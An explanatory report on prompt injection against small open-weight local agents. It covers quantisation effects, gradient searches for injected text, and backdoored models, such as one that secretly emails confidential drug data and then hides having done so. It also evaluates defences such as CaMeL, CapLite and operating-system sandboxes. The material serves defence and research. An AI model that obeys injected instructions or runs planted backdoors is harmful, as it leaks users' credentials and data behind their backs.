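Training models of several sizes on the same examples would be the most informative experiment. SecAlign's results cover models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works as well at 1 to 4 billion, where the sycophancy study found instruction tuning least reliable. Qwen3.5-4B would be a good first model to train because it is competent at AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and fairly easy to hijack, so both a gain in resistance and a loss of utility would be visible.

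## What changes when anyone can download and modify the model

Developers usually test a model at full precision, in the form they release, but the copy on someone's laptop may be different. The laptop's owner, or a stranger who uploaded the copy, may have rounded its weights to 4 bits, trained it further for agent work, or set a context window too short to hold the harness's instructions. Attackers can download the same files, practise attacks on them and publish altered versions.

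### Rounding weights to 4 bits

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. To quantise a model, a program typically divides the weights into small groups, spaces 16 levels evenly over each group's range, and replaces every weight with the number of the nearest level. Suppose a group has four weights between −0.70 and 0.80, so that the levels are 0.10 apart:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
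|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.70 | −0.34 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Stored level (0 to 15) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Restored | −0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the products. With inputs of 1, 1, 3 and 1, the original weights give −0.03 and the weights restored after rounding give +0.10. If a positive total favoured a tool call and a negative one plain text, rounding would have changed what the agent did. A real model adds up thousands of products and many of the errors cancel, so rounding matters most when two responses were almost equally likely.

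#### Effects on refusals

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the 16-bit originals. In one test, the model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and Kaya checked whether it continued the answer. In the other, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the answer from the start. As scored by a judge model, the 4-bit copies' compliance differed from the originals' by the following number of percentage points.

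| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompt | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two changes in compliance were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. Qwen's increase was larger when measured with human labels, at 19.4 points, but that estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4). The 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had become more reluctant in general rather than better at recognising harm.

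Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the change. The effect therefore depends on which weights move in which direction, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. Q4_K_M, a widely used 4-bit format for the program llama.cpp, changed neither of the two models Kaya tested with it. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar in which other low-precision builds changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while no Q4_K_M build changed them by more than 3.

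*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) measured larger losses with a different 4-bit method. Qwen3-4B agreed to help with 53.7% of deceptive requests, up from 42.7%. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, but with 300 requests that difference could be due to chance. Qwen3-1.7B's compliance rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of its answers that were incoherent and repetitive also rose, from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent compliance was probably incoherent text that contained no refusal.

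Earlier studies conflict as well. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) summarises them as inconclusive for models quantised after training. It also cites a finding that small models vary more between methods than large ones do.

#### What this means for injection

Refusing harmful requests and ignoring injected instructions are separate behaviours, so a change in refusals is weak evidence about how a model handles injection. Rounding the weights could make an agent more likely to adopt the attacker's instruction, or less able to carry it out. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B's score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, and a model that impaired would write few working commands for either the user or an attacker.

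*1,299 Security Tests Against a 350M Language Model* (Gouru, 2026) reports the nearest measurement of whether quantisation changes a model's susceptibility. The 4-bit build behaved like the original in most categories, but the share of attempts that extracted secrets from the system prompt rose from 2% to 20%. The 2% figure is one partial leak in 51 attempts, and the model is much smaller than any that people normally use as agents. A direct test would run the same agent benchmark on the original and quantised versions of a model and compare both benign utility and attack success rate.

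### Fine-tuning for agent work

People fine-tune small models to improve their tool use. They can do this with little compute by training a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional weights, while leaving the original weights fixed. The training examples are usually tasks that an agent completed successfully, so they train the model to continue to the next tool call, and few or none train it to decline. Refusals can therefore become rarer even if every example is harmless.

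Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, found that safety-trained models refused less and were more likely to carry out harmful tasks after fine-tuning on agent tasks. They partly countered this by automatically adding a short text to the start of the agent's responses, chosen to restore refusals without hurting ordinary work. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists harmless fine-tuning, rounding the weights and adding random noise to them among the changes that can weaken safety training.

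A model can refuse less often even when its weights stay the same. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that letting small models retrieve documents consistently lowered their refusal rates. With retrieval, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B refused some sets of harmful requests about as rarely as "uncensored" builds, whose makers had edited the weights to suppress refusals. A developer who compares refusals before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same harness both times, so that the effect of a different harness isn't mistaken for the effect of fine-tuning.

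Weaker refusals matter most for injected instructions that look harmful no matter who gives them, such as an order to encrypt the user's documents. Fine-tuning on agent tasks might also teach a model to obey tool output, as Qwen3's tool-use training may have done. Hahm and colleagues' finding concerns harmful tasks, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning has this effect.

### When the rules don't fit in the context

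A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and people often set the limit low to save memory. If the conversation grows too long, the harness or the program that runs the model has to shorten it or stop.

Suppose the context limit is 8,000 tokens. The system prompt and tool descriptions take 3,000, the user's request takes 50, and the agent reads five files of 2,000 tokens each, for a total of 13,050. If the software removes the oldest text first, it drops the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the request and the first file, leaving only the other four files. If one of them is the contractor's notes, his line about the credentials may be the only instruction left.

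This can happen early in a session if the harness has long instructions. Calrissian's blog post *Small Models and OpenClaw* says that OpenClaw's system prompt, tool descriptions and workspace files can exceed 150,000 characters, or very roughly 37,000 tokens. It quotes a warning from OpenClaw's documentation: "Small cards truncate context and leak safety." The post is pseudonymous and reports no test, so it is better evidence of the documentation's advice than of how often rules disappear.

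Some software drops the oldest text, but a program can also keep the system prompt and remove messages from the middle, summarise earlier turns, or return an error. An owner can check whether the model keeps following the system prompt by adding a harmless rule to it, such as ending every answer with a certain word, and having the model read several long files. Losing the rules would matter because, in the skill-file benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, a rule in the system prompt nearly halved the success of ambiguous injections against three commercial models.

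Raising the context limit of Gemma 4 12B adds little to the memory that its weights take. With other models, the extra memory may force the owner to choose between a longer context and a larger model.

### Practising on an exact copy

An attacker who targets a hosted model has to send attempts to its provider, who can record them. With an open-weight model, the attacker can run the same model and harness on their own computer, plant an instruction in a file, see what the agent does, and revise the wording until it works. If only one wording in 500 works, the victim's logs will show only that one, because the attacker tried the others on their own copy.

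The weights also let him search more efficiently. Let *y* be the tool call he wants and *z* the text he plants. The search tries to lower the loss

*L*(*z*) = −log P(*y* | context containing *z*).

If changes to the text raise the probability of the call from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5, the loss falls from 9.2 to 1.6. Trying every possible text would take far too long, so the search program uses the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in the model's input would change the loss, to pick promising replacement words. It tries some of them, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats. The result is often gibberish because the loss doesn't measure readability.

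Agnihotri and colleagues ran such a search on a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B. It took three hours on four data-centre graphics cards. They wanted a short text that would make the 4-bit model comply with harmful requests while the 16-bit original refused them. They optimised it on 24 requests and then tried it on 426 others. A judge model found harmful compliance at these rates:

| Model and requests | Without the text | With the text |
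|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, 24 requests used in the search | 29.2% | 45.8% |
| 4-bit, 426 new requests | 44.1% | 46.2% |
| 16-bit, 426 new requests | 35.9% | 32.6% |

The text hardly worked on new requests, but it did make the 4-bit model sound more compliant. The share of its answers without a typical refusal phrase rose from 46% to 80%. The search had optimised only for an agreeable opening, and the model often produced one without the harmful content. This problem is smaller for an attacker who optimises for a complete tool call, because the harness executes the call whatever the model writes next.

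This experiment is a limited test of what searches can do, because it concerned jailbreaks and the researchers made the task harder by requiring the two versions to respond differently. Pandya and colleagues also used the weights and had far more success against models trained to ignore injected text.

#### How well attacks transfer

An attack found on one model or prompt *transfers* if it also works on another. The drop in attack success between 24 known requests and 426 new ones shows how poor transfer can be even within the same model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* also cites work by Belkhiter and colleagues, in which quantised models resisted transferred attacks better but were easier to attack directly. So an attacker gains from having the same build as the victim, at the same precision.

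An attacker can often guess which build the user runs, because many people use the same few models in the same formats. He usually can't know the user's exact request or the other files in the context. To allow for that, he can optimise the injected text over many likely requests, though results from Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that 24 requests may not be enough.

Attackers can succeed without access to the model's weights. In the public competition described earlier, participants broke every hosted or large agent at least occasionally by revising ordinary text. A gradient search is unnecessary against an agent that obeys a plain request, as Qwen3-8B did in the OpenClaw demonstration.

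### Poisoned copies

So far the attacker has controlled only the text the agent reads. With open weights, the attacker can also alter the model and offer it for download. A *backdoor* is behaviour deliberately trained into a model to appear only under a certain condition, called the trigger. Until the trigger occurs, the model works normally.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the software-security company Semgrep, trained an open-weight model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to, according to Digital Trends. She then used ten poisoned training examples to make the model write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the computer where the code runs. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. According to the article, the model produced the flaw reliably, but the article doesn't name the models or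 give the number of tests.

She also found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones. This is plausible, since a model that learns quickly from a few examples may pick up bad behaviour just as quickly. But small models can be poisoned too. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) trained an adapter for a model of only half a billion parameters on about 200 artificial examples, half of them ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals. When the user mentioned confidential drug data, the model used a dummy email tool to send the data to an outside address, then answered the question helpfully without mentioning the email. Kaplan gives no success rate, and his company sells software that monitors such behaviour.

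Other demonstrations used models and tools closer to those in everyday use. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50 and ran the model in a coding agent. The agent behaved normally until a trigger phrase made it steal credentials. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the same backdoor in five models, each with a single adapter. Every change the models made to the Linux kernel contained the malicious code, while their other work looked normal.

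The trigger can be the way a developer formats code rather than a phrase. In *Poison with Style*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time when that style was present, and neither safety prompts nor protective fine-tuning stopped them.

A backdoor could also make prompt injection harder to spot. If the backdoor's trigger is an unusual phrase, an attacker can put that phrase in meeting notes without writing any instruction, so a detector that scans documents for commands would find nothing suspicious.

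#### How a poisoned copy might reach a user

Many laptop users download a model that someone else has quantised or fine-tuned, and an attacker can publish a poisoned model under a plausible name or a poisoned adapter for a clean model. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues on an even less visible method, in which the attacker chooses the weights so that the model is harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. A user who tests only the 16-bit version would miss that backdoor.

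Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is only weak reassurance, because the essay also argues that nobody could reliably detect such poisoning.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* disputes this conclusion. An altered model has a different *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file, so a user who checks the hash against the original developer's can rule out a later alteration. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights or examine a model's hidden states. In one case, Anthropic's probes separated its own backdoored models' triggered behaviour from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic knew what it had planted, however, and a user looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't.

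A matching hash proves that the file is the one its developer released, but it can't show that the developer was honest or that nobody slipped poisoned text into the training data. It also doesn't help with a third party's 4-bit build, whose hash differs from the original's because quantising changes the file. The safest course is to use a build from the developer, or to download the original and quantise it oneself.

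Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for backdoors without being given the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise some of their poisoned training examples, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and ranks them by how strongly each produces the attention and output patterns typical of a trigger. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that writes a different flaw into each program would probably be harder to find.

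### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts connections only from the same machine by default, but many owners change that setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 different Ollama servers reachable from the internet over 293 days of scanning.

| Finding | Share of servers |
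|---|---|
| Report support for tool calls | over 48% |
| Have a model in Q4_K_M format | 48% |
| Have a model of 8 to 14 billion parameters (the most common size) | 26% |
| Appeared in only one observation | 36% |

The number of servers reachable at any one moment is much smaller than the total. About 23,000 servers appeared repeatedly and accounted for most of the observations. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, so the figures mostly describe older models.

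More than 80,000 of these servers reported support for tool calls, which SentinelLABS regard as the most serious risk they found. But a model server only produces the text of a tool call, and a harness has to execute it. The scan shows that the models can write such calls, but not how many of the servers are connected to a harness with a shell. Some are probably just chat models on home computers.

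A stranger who reaches an open server doesn't need indirect prompt injection, because he can type requests himself. He can use the owner's hardware for free, for example to write spam. If the server is connected to a collection of private documents, he may be able to ask for their contents. Anyone can also see which models an open server has and in what format, so an attacker can download the same build and practise injection attacks on it.

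### What a hosted provider can do

When an agent uses a hosted model, every file it reads passes through the provider's computers. The provider can run one classifier to look for planted instructions before the text reaches the model, and another to examine the model's output. If the same suspicious text turned up in hundreds of customers' files, the provider could also notice a campaign that no single victim would recognise.

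A provider that hosts a model can also correct a weakness for all its customers at once. Developers of downloadable models can publish a better version but can't recall the old files, so an attack text that works on a downloaded copy will keep working until its owner replaces that copy.

Account bans help less against prompt injection than against other misuse. A contractor who hides an instruction in his notes doesn't need an account with the provider, because the request comes from the victim's account. A ban can stop him from practising the attack on the hosted model, unless he opens another account.

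These safeguards are available to providers, but not every provider applies all of them to tool output. To benefit from them, the user also has to send private documents to another company and trust it with them. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* (2026) rates local models as somewhat safer in that respect, but warns that a local model from an untrusted developer may still behave maliciously.

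A user can lose a provider's protection without noticing. OpenClaw can switch to another model when the first one fails, for instance when the user reaches a usage limit, and Calrissian warns that it does so without notifying the user. If the next model on the list is a small local one, the session continues with the same tools and unread emails but without the provider's filters.

### What open weights let defenders do

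The owner of a local model can test the exact version that will run and keep using it. The provider of a hosted model may change the weights or filters after the test. Open weights also help independent researchers. Ye, Yu and their colleagues needed access to the models' internals for their role probes and edits to hidden states, and other groups can repeat this work on the same files.

Owners can also make their copy harder to attack. They can train it to ignore instructions in data, as SecAlign did with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, or compare several 4-bit builds and keep the one that behaves most like the original. Kaya recommends comparing every build with its original and including an 8-bit version as a control. At 8 bits, the judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of prompts even though the overall rates hardly changed, so a few changed verdicts don't prove anything about a 4-bit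 build.

A local program can read the model's hidden states and pause the agent if a probe detects an injection. Outside customers of a hosted model normally can't do this. But the attacker can download the same model and, if the probe is public, search for text that the probe misses. If the owner keeps the probe or a fine-tuned adapter private, the attacker no longer has an exact copy to test against. Agnihotri and colleagues measured poor transfer, which suggests that this could make optimised attacks less reliable, but it would do little against a plainly worded request that works on many models.

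Few people who install an agent on a laptop will train a model or build a probe. A research group can do the work once and publish the result, as Meta did with the SecAlign models. Users then have to decide whether to trust the model they download.

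## Defences that work when the model cannot be trusted

The owner of a laptop agent usually can't tell in advance whether its model will ignore an injected instruction, but can control which tool calls the harness executes and what the operating system lets a command do. If they are set correctly, these limits hold whatever the model outputs. A warning in the system prompt is easier to add, but it works only if the model follows it.

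### Warnings in the prompt

A prompt guardrail tells the model to treat text in files and tool results as data and to ignore any instructions there. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measured its effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model was asked to summarise a text containing an injected tool call, which was worded in one of six ways. It produced the attacker's call in 20 of 144 samples without the guardrail and 18 of 144 with it.

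The most effective wording, a claim that the document's owner required the call, worked in 50% of samples without the guardrail and 46% with it. In a simulated agent based on these measured rates, an attacker who tried this wording ten times had an estimated 99.8% chance of success without the guardrail and 99.5% with it.

They also ran two models as complete agents on 13 tasks with simulated tools. The table shows how often each model proposed the attacker's call, with each figure based on 156 attacked runs.

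| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 86% |
| Guardrail | 65% | 55% |
| Guardrail and spotlighting | 47% | 42% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% |

*Spotlighting* marks untrusted text, in this case with a special character throughout, so that the model can tell it from the user's request. The detector was the same model, prompted in a separate call to judge whether a text contained an injection. The detector worked well with the 7B model, which still completed every ordinary task. The 1.5B model completed only 37% of ordinary tasks with the detector, compared with 50% without any defence. The attacks were fixed texts, so these results don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who tries to evade it.

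Xu and colleagues tested similar defences on AgentDojo with eight models, seven of them small:

| Added defence | Benign utility | Successful attacks (of 7,432) | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 1,258 | 32,500 |
| Spotlighting | 43.7% | 1,229 | 30,000 |
| User's request repeated | 47.6% | 969 | 83,100 |
| Detector | 26.7% | 224 | 23,000 |
| Tool filter | 32.7% | 226 | 11,100 |

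Spotlighting made almost no difference here. The detector and the tool filter, which hides every tool the task doesn't seem to need, stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but both made the agents much less useful. The effect of such measures evidently varies with the model and their implementation, so an owner would have to test them on the model in use.

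A harness can delete role markers from outside text before the model reads it, a small precaution that matters particularly for local models. OpenClaw's official documentation page *Prompt injection* warns that some programs that serve local models convert a role marker typed in a file into the real special token, so a file could forge a system message. OpenClaw therefore deletes the markers of common open-weight models. This blocks forgeries that use those markers but does not stop instructions written in plain words.

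### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often send another email or add another file. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, an attacker facing a *p* of 50% has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 99.9% chance in ten. That is why lowering *p* to 46% achieved so little. Even a defence that lowers *p* to 5% leaves the attacker a 40% chance over ten attempts.

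Real attempts are not independent, because a text that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again, and a model that always picks its most probable output will usually respond to the same context in the same way. Aljumaily and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-1.5B would obey at least one of ten independent attempts 99.6% of the time, but only 93.6% if the attacker kept resending one prompt.

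The success rate also varies by task. With the guardrail and spotlighting, the best wording succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B in 44% of single attempts. Applying the formula to that average gives a 99.7% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. When the researchers applied the formula to each task separately and then averaged the results, they got 60%, because some tasks were easy to hijack and others were hardly ever hijacked. The contractor faces one user with one task, so the rate for that task matters more than the average.

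Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the text may do better on the fifth attempt than on the first, and the formula then gives too low a figure.

### Four defences that rely on the model's own plan

An *enforcement defence* is code outside the model that allows or blocks each proposed tool call. To do this, the code needs information about which calls the user's task requires. Xu and colleagues compared four systems that get this information from a language model, and had each small model produce it for itself.

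Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise the project folder and email the summary to a colleague, Anna, whose address is in the request. The agent has separate tools for reading files, sending email and uploading files, and no shell. The contractor's notes still contain the instruction to upload the credentials.

With *CaMeL*, the model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before it reads any file. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks that record against fixed rules before each tool call. If the request calls for a summary of a file, a second copy of the model, without tools, reads the file and returns the summary as a value in the program. Text in the file can change the summary, but it can't add a tool call, such as an upload, because the program is already written.

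With *Progent*, the model writes a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments, and code checks every call against it. For this task, a good policy would allow an email to Anna and no uploads. The model updates the policy after each successful call. If the policy ever allows too much, the code lets the attacker's call through.

*IPIGuard* has the model draw up a graph of the calls it expects to make, showing which results feed into which later calls. Any calls the agent adds while it works must be read-only, so it can't upload anything unless the original graph includes an upload. But if the graph includes an email whose recipient the agent has to look up, injected text may still influence who receives it.

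*DRIFT* checks each call against the model's own plan and checklist, and another component tries to remove injected instructions from tool results.

#### Results on 15 models

Each system faced the standard AgentDojo attack in 13,935 runs, 929 for each model. Utility and token figures are averages over the models.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Tokens per task |
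|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |

The pattern follows from what the model writes. A mistake in a policy, graph or checklist can permit something the user never wanted. Progent's policies also blocked too much. Depending on the model, they stopped between 25% and 77% of the write calls (calls that change something, such as sending an email) that agents attempted under attack. A mistake in a CaMeL program usually stops the program from running, so neither the user nor the attacker gets anything. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of tasks ended without a runnable program. CaMeL gives the model up to ten attempts to repair its code, which accounts for much of the token use.

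Larger models didn't reliably write better plans. With Progent, attacks on Qwen3 models succeeded in 3.0% of runs at 1.7 billion parameters and 14.2% at 32 billion, so the policies didn't make up for the larger model's greater susceptibility. A defence can also backfire. Llama-3.1-8B carried out 33 attacks with no defence, 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard. The reason isn't clear, because the model's success at ordinary tasks hardly changed under IPIGuard.

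Attacks that suit a defence's weak point succeeded much more often. When the injected text told the agent to open the attacker's web address, 85 of 168 attempts succeeded without a defence, 69 with IPIGuard and none with CaMeL. IPIGuard allows this because it counts opening a page as reading.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to all four systems, because their developers designed and tested them mainly with large hosted models. The models might also write better programs and policies with thinking switched on. Xu and colleagues adapted the systems to their own test harness but kept the original algorithms and prompts.

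#### Zeros that come from inaction

No attacks succeeded against four models when they ran with DRIFT, but those agents did very little. LFM2.5-2.6B completed 72.2% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 5.2% with DRIFT. Granite 4.2 8B was just as inactive, and its average token use fell from 33,800 to 5,600 per task, which suggests that most runs ended almost immediately.

Xu and colleagues attribute a zero attack success rate to inaction when the model's utility is below 10% both with and without an attack. CaMeL's zero on Granite is another case of inaction, because the model returned no code in 68% of tasks.

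The cut-off at 10% is arbitrary, and an agent that completes 15% of its tasks has also lost many chances to do harm. This table therefore gives utility under attack for five of the models, with successful attacks out of 929 in brackets:

| Model | No defence | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 68.3% (115) | 4.7% (0) | 16.4% (17) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.9% (191) | 71.9% (46) | 29.6% (0) |
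| Granite 4.2 8B | 56.0% (296) | 4.7% (0) | 7.3% (0) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4% (114) | 73.6% (12) | 36.5% (0) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 63.4% (357) | 57.1% (28) | 55.5% (0) |

CaMeL suits Gemma 4 12B. With it, the model lost only about eight points of utility under attack and carried out none of the 357 attacks that had succeeded without a defence. Anyone running Qwen3.5-9B has to choose between DRIFT, which stopped most attacks and preserved most of the agent's usefulness, and CaMeL, which stopped all of them but left the agent completing little more than a third of its tasks.

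### CapLite

Xu and colleagues designed *CapLite* so that no security decision depends on anything the model writes. Code works out which tools can change anything from their names, descriptions and argument types. It also lists every value in the user's request, such as addresses, amounts, dates and quoted phrases. When the model proposes an action, code compares it with the tool classification and the list of values.

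The request to email Anna a summary would go through these steps:

1. The *Planner* is a call to the model with only the request and the tool documentation. It returns one write, an email to the address in the request, with the message text left open. Code then fixes the list of writes, and nothing later can add, remove or reorder them.
2. The *Reader* lists the folder and opens the notes, using at most ten read-only calls. The contractor's instruction enters the context here. If the model now proposes an upload, the harness refuses, since the Reader can't use a tool that changes anything. It also can't open a web address that isn't in the request.
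3. The *Binder* fills in arguments that the Planner left open, such as the identifier of a calendar event. Code extracts possible values from the tool results, and the model can only choose one of them, choose none or ask the user. For anything that decides whom or what the write affects, code first removes the values that aren't in the request. Anna's address is already in place, so the Binder has nothing to do.
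4. The *Composer* writes the text of the email from what the Reader found.
5. The *Mediator*, which is ordinary code, checks that the recipient exactly matches an address in the request, then sends the email.

A final call to the model produces a summary of what happened for the user. Even if the model treats the contractor's line as an instruction, the credentials don't go to his server, because the plan contains no upload and the request doesn't include his address.

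#### What the tests showed

None of the 13,935 standard attacks succeeded, nor did the version that names the tools to call. The web-address and planted-record attacks also failed.

For attacks of this kind, the zero is stronger evidence than a low rate from a trained model would be, because the design prevents an attacker from adding a write, however the attack is worded. The researchers tested the two essential parts by removing them. Without the Mediator, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the Planner could add writes after reading the files, 53 succeeded, because an attacker could then ask for an extra action using values already in the request.

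CapLite reduces average utility under attack from 50.2% to 29.0%. The loss is much larger for competent models, with Qwen3.5-4B falling from 80.9% to 35.1%. In 43% of the failures on ordinary tasks, the plan contained the wrong writes or lacked one it needed. The plan also can't repeat an action for every item in a list that the agent hasn't read yet. However, CapLite uses fewer tokens per task than the undefended agent, 17,100 compared with 28,000.

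Requiring an exact match also means that CapLite sometimes has to question the user. If the user writes "email it to Anna" and her address is only in the contacts file, code cannot confirm that the address is hers, so CapLite asks. Each such question counted as a failure in the tests. These made up about a tenth of all failures, so an owner willing to answer the questions would see slightly better results.

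#### What CapLite leaves open

CapLite doesn't control the text of a message. Suppose the user asks the agent to send the summary back to the contractor. The contractor's notes could contain instructions for the Reader to open the credentials file, which is only a read, and for the Composer to include its contents in the email. The Mediator would send the email because the user had named the recipient. Keeping credentials out of the folder the agent can read would prevent this.

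The final answer isn't protected either. In one AgentDojo attack, a travel-site review contains an instruction to recommend a certain hotel, and CapLite's agent repeated the planted sentence to the user. Injected text can also change a date or time. All the evidence comes from one benchmark with well-named tools, and CapLite's developers ran the comparison.

### Whether these checks work for a shell

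AgentDojo has no shell, so we can only infer from CapLite's rules how it would handle one. CapLite classifies a tool by the first verb in its name and description. "Send" and "delete" count as writes and "get" and "list" as reads, but "run" and "execute" are in neither group. CapLite refuses tools it can't classify, so a typical shell tool wouldn't work.

A developer could add "run" to the list of writes. The tool's only argument, the command, would then count as deciding what the action affects and would have to match text in the request, so the user would have to type the command. If the developer instead marked the command as free text, like the body of an email, the check would accept any command and guarantee nothing.

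A shell command has no separate fields for code to check, and the same command can do different things at different times. For example, a command that builds a project runs whatever is in the build file, which the contractor may have edited.

Fixing the commands in advance, as CapLite does with its writes, would work for predictable jobs such as converting every image in a folder, but not for most debugging, where the next command depends on the last error message.

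#### Checking the command

Aljumaily and colleagues included a simulated shell among their 12 tools, along with tools for email, files, web requests and industrial settings. They put four increasingly strict programs between the model and the tools. The first checks only whether the task allows the tool. The second and third also check the arguments, the third more carefully. The fourth permits only the specific actions that the task needs and restricts where confidential data can go.

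| Check | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: executed | 7B: proposed | 7B: executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument check | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Careful argument check | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Specific actions | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |

The "proposed" columns give the share of runs in which the model output the attacker's call, and the "executed" columns give the share in which the attack took effect. The checks did not change how often the models proposed the attacker's call, only how often the attack took effect. Every attack that got past the strictest check came from one task, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write.

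The two argument checks look equally good here because the models didn't vary how they wrote a call, but an attacker would. The 33 effective variations collected include attaching a second command to a permitted one. The simple check would have admitted 18 of them, the careful one 6 and the strictest 1.

This is the closest available thing to a test in a shell, but it is an easy test. For each task, the strictest check received the same list of authorised actions that the scoring program used, so much of its success was guaranteed. No such list exists when a user types an open-ended request into a terminal agent.

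The smaller model completed 71% of ordinary tasks with the strictest check and 50% without any check. Without a check, it took unauthorised actions in 40% of runs even when there was no attack, and the strictest check prevented these mistakes. Limiting a small model's actions may therefore improve its work as well as its security, though the gain in task completion could be anywhere from 5 to 35 percentage points.

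A practical compromise is to give the agent separate tools for common jobs, such as moving or converting a file, and to check the arguments it passes to them. The agent would use the shell only for other jobs, in an environment where a bad command can do little damage.

### Limits set by the operating system

The operating system applies its rules when a program tries to open a file or connect to another computer, so it doesn't need to interpret the command that started the program. The same rule applies whether the program is a simple copying tool or a script that the attacker disguised. In a sandbox, any program that the sandboxed program starts is under the same restrictions.

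Four limits cover most of the damage an injected command can do:

| Limit | What it prevents | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to the folder | Deleting, encrypting or altering files | The agent can't edit files or save its work there |
| No network | Uploading files and downloading malicious programs | Email, web searches and installing software |
| A separate account or machine | Reading the owner's other files, changing start-up settings | Time to set it up and copy files across |
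| No credentials within reach | Stealing keys and misusing accounts | The agent can't log in to services or publish code |

The original task, summarising the project folder, requires nothing in the last column. The harness can give the agent's shell read-only access to that folder, keep the credentials elsewhere, block the network and return the summary as text. The contractor's instruction can then still distort the summary or waste the agent's time, but no command will upload or delete anything, even if the model follows the instruction completely.

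Other tasks need more access. An agent that edits code has to write to the project, and it could leave a malicious line that runs when the user starts the program outside the sandbox. Giving the agent a copy and reviewing its changes before accepting them is safer, but this takes time and requires a user who can read code.

An agent that handles email may not need network access itself. The OpenClaw agent that sent its owner's bank statement to a stranger only had to summarise new mail. A separate program could have fetched the messages and saved them in a folder for the agent to read, so the agent would have needed no network access and no way to send anything. With this setup, the agent couldn't reply on the owner's behalf.

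#### A documented local set-up

In *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, Winkler describes how to run Qwen Code, an open-source harness, with a local model on a Mac. The agent starts with read and write access to one working directory and a connection to the model server on the same machine. The user can then add permissions one at a time.

Winkler uses nono, a tool that applies the Mac's built-in sandboxing, instead of a container or a virtual machine. A *container* packages a program with its own restricted view of files and network, and a *virtual machine* simulates a complete computer. Both take memory that a local model needs. Winkler's guide includes tests of whether the agent can reach the network, read or write outside its directory, get around the rules through links, or use the clipboard.

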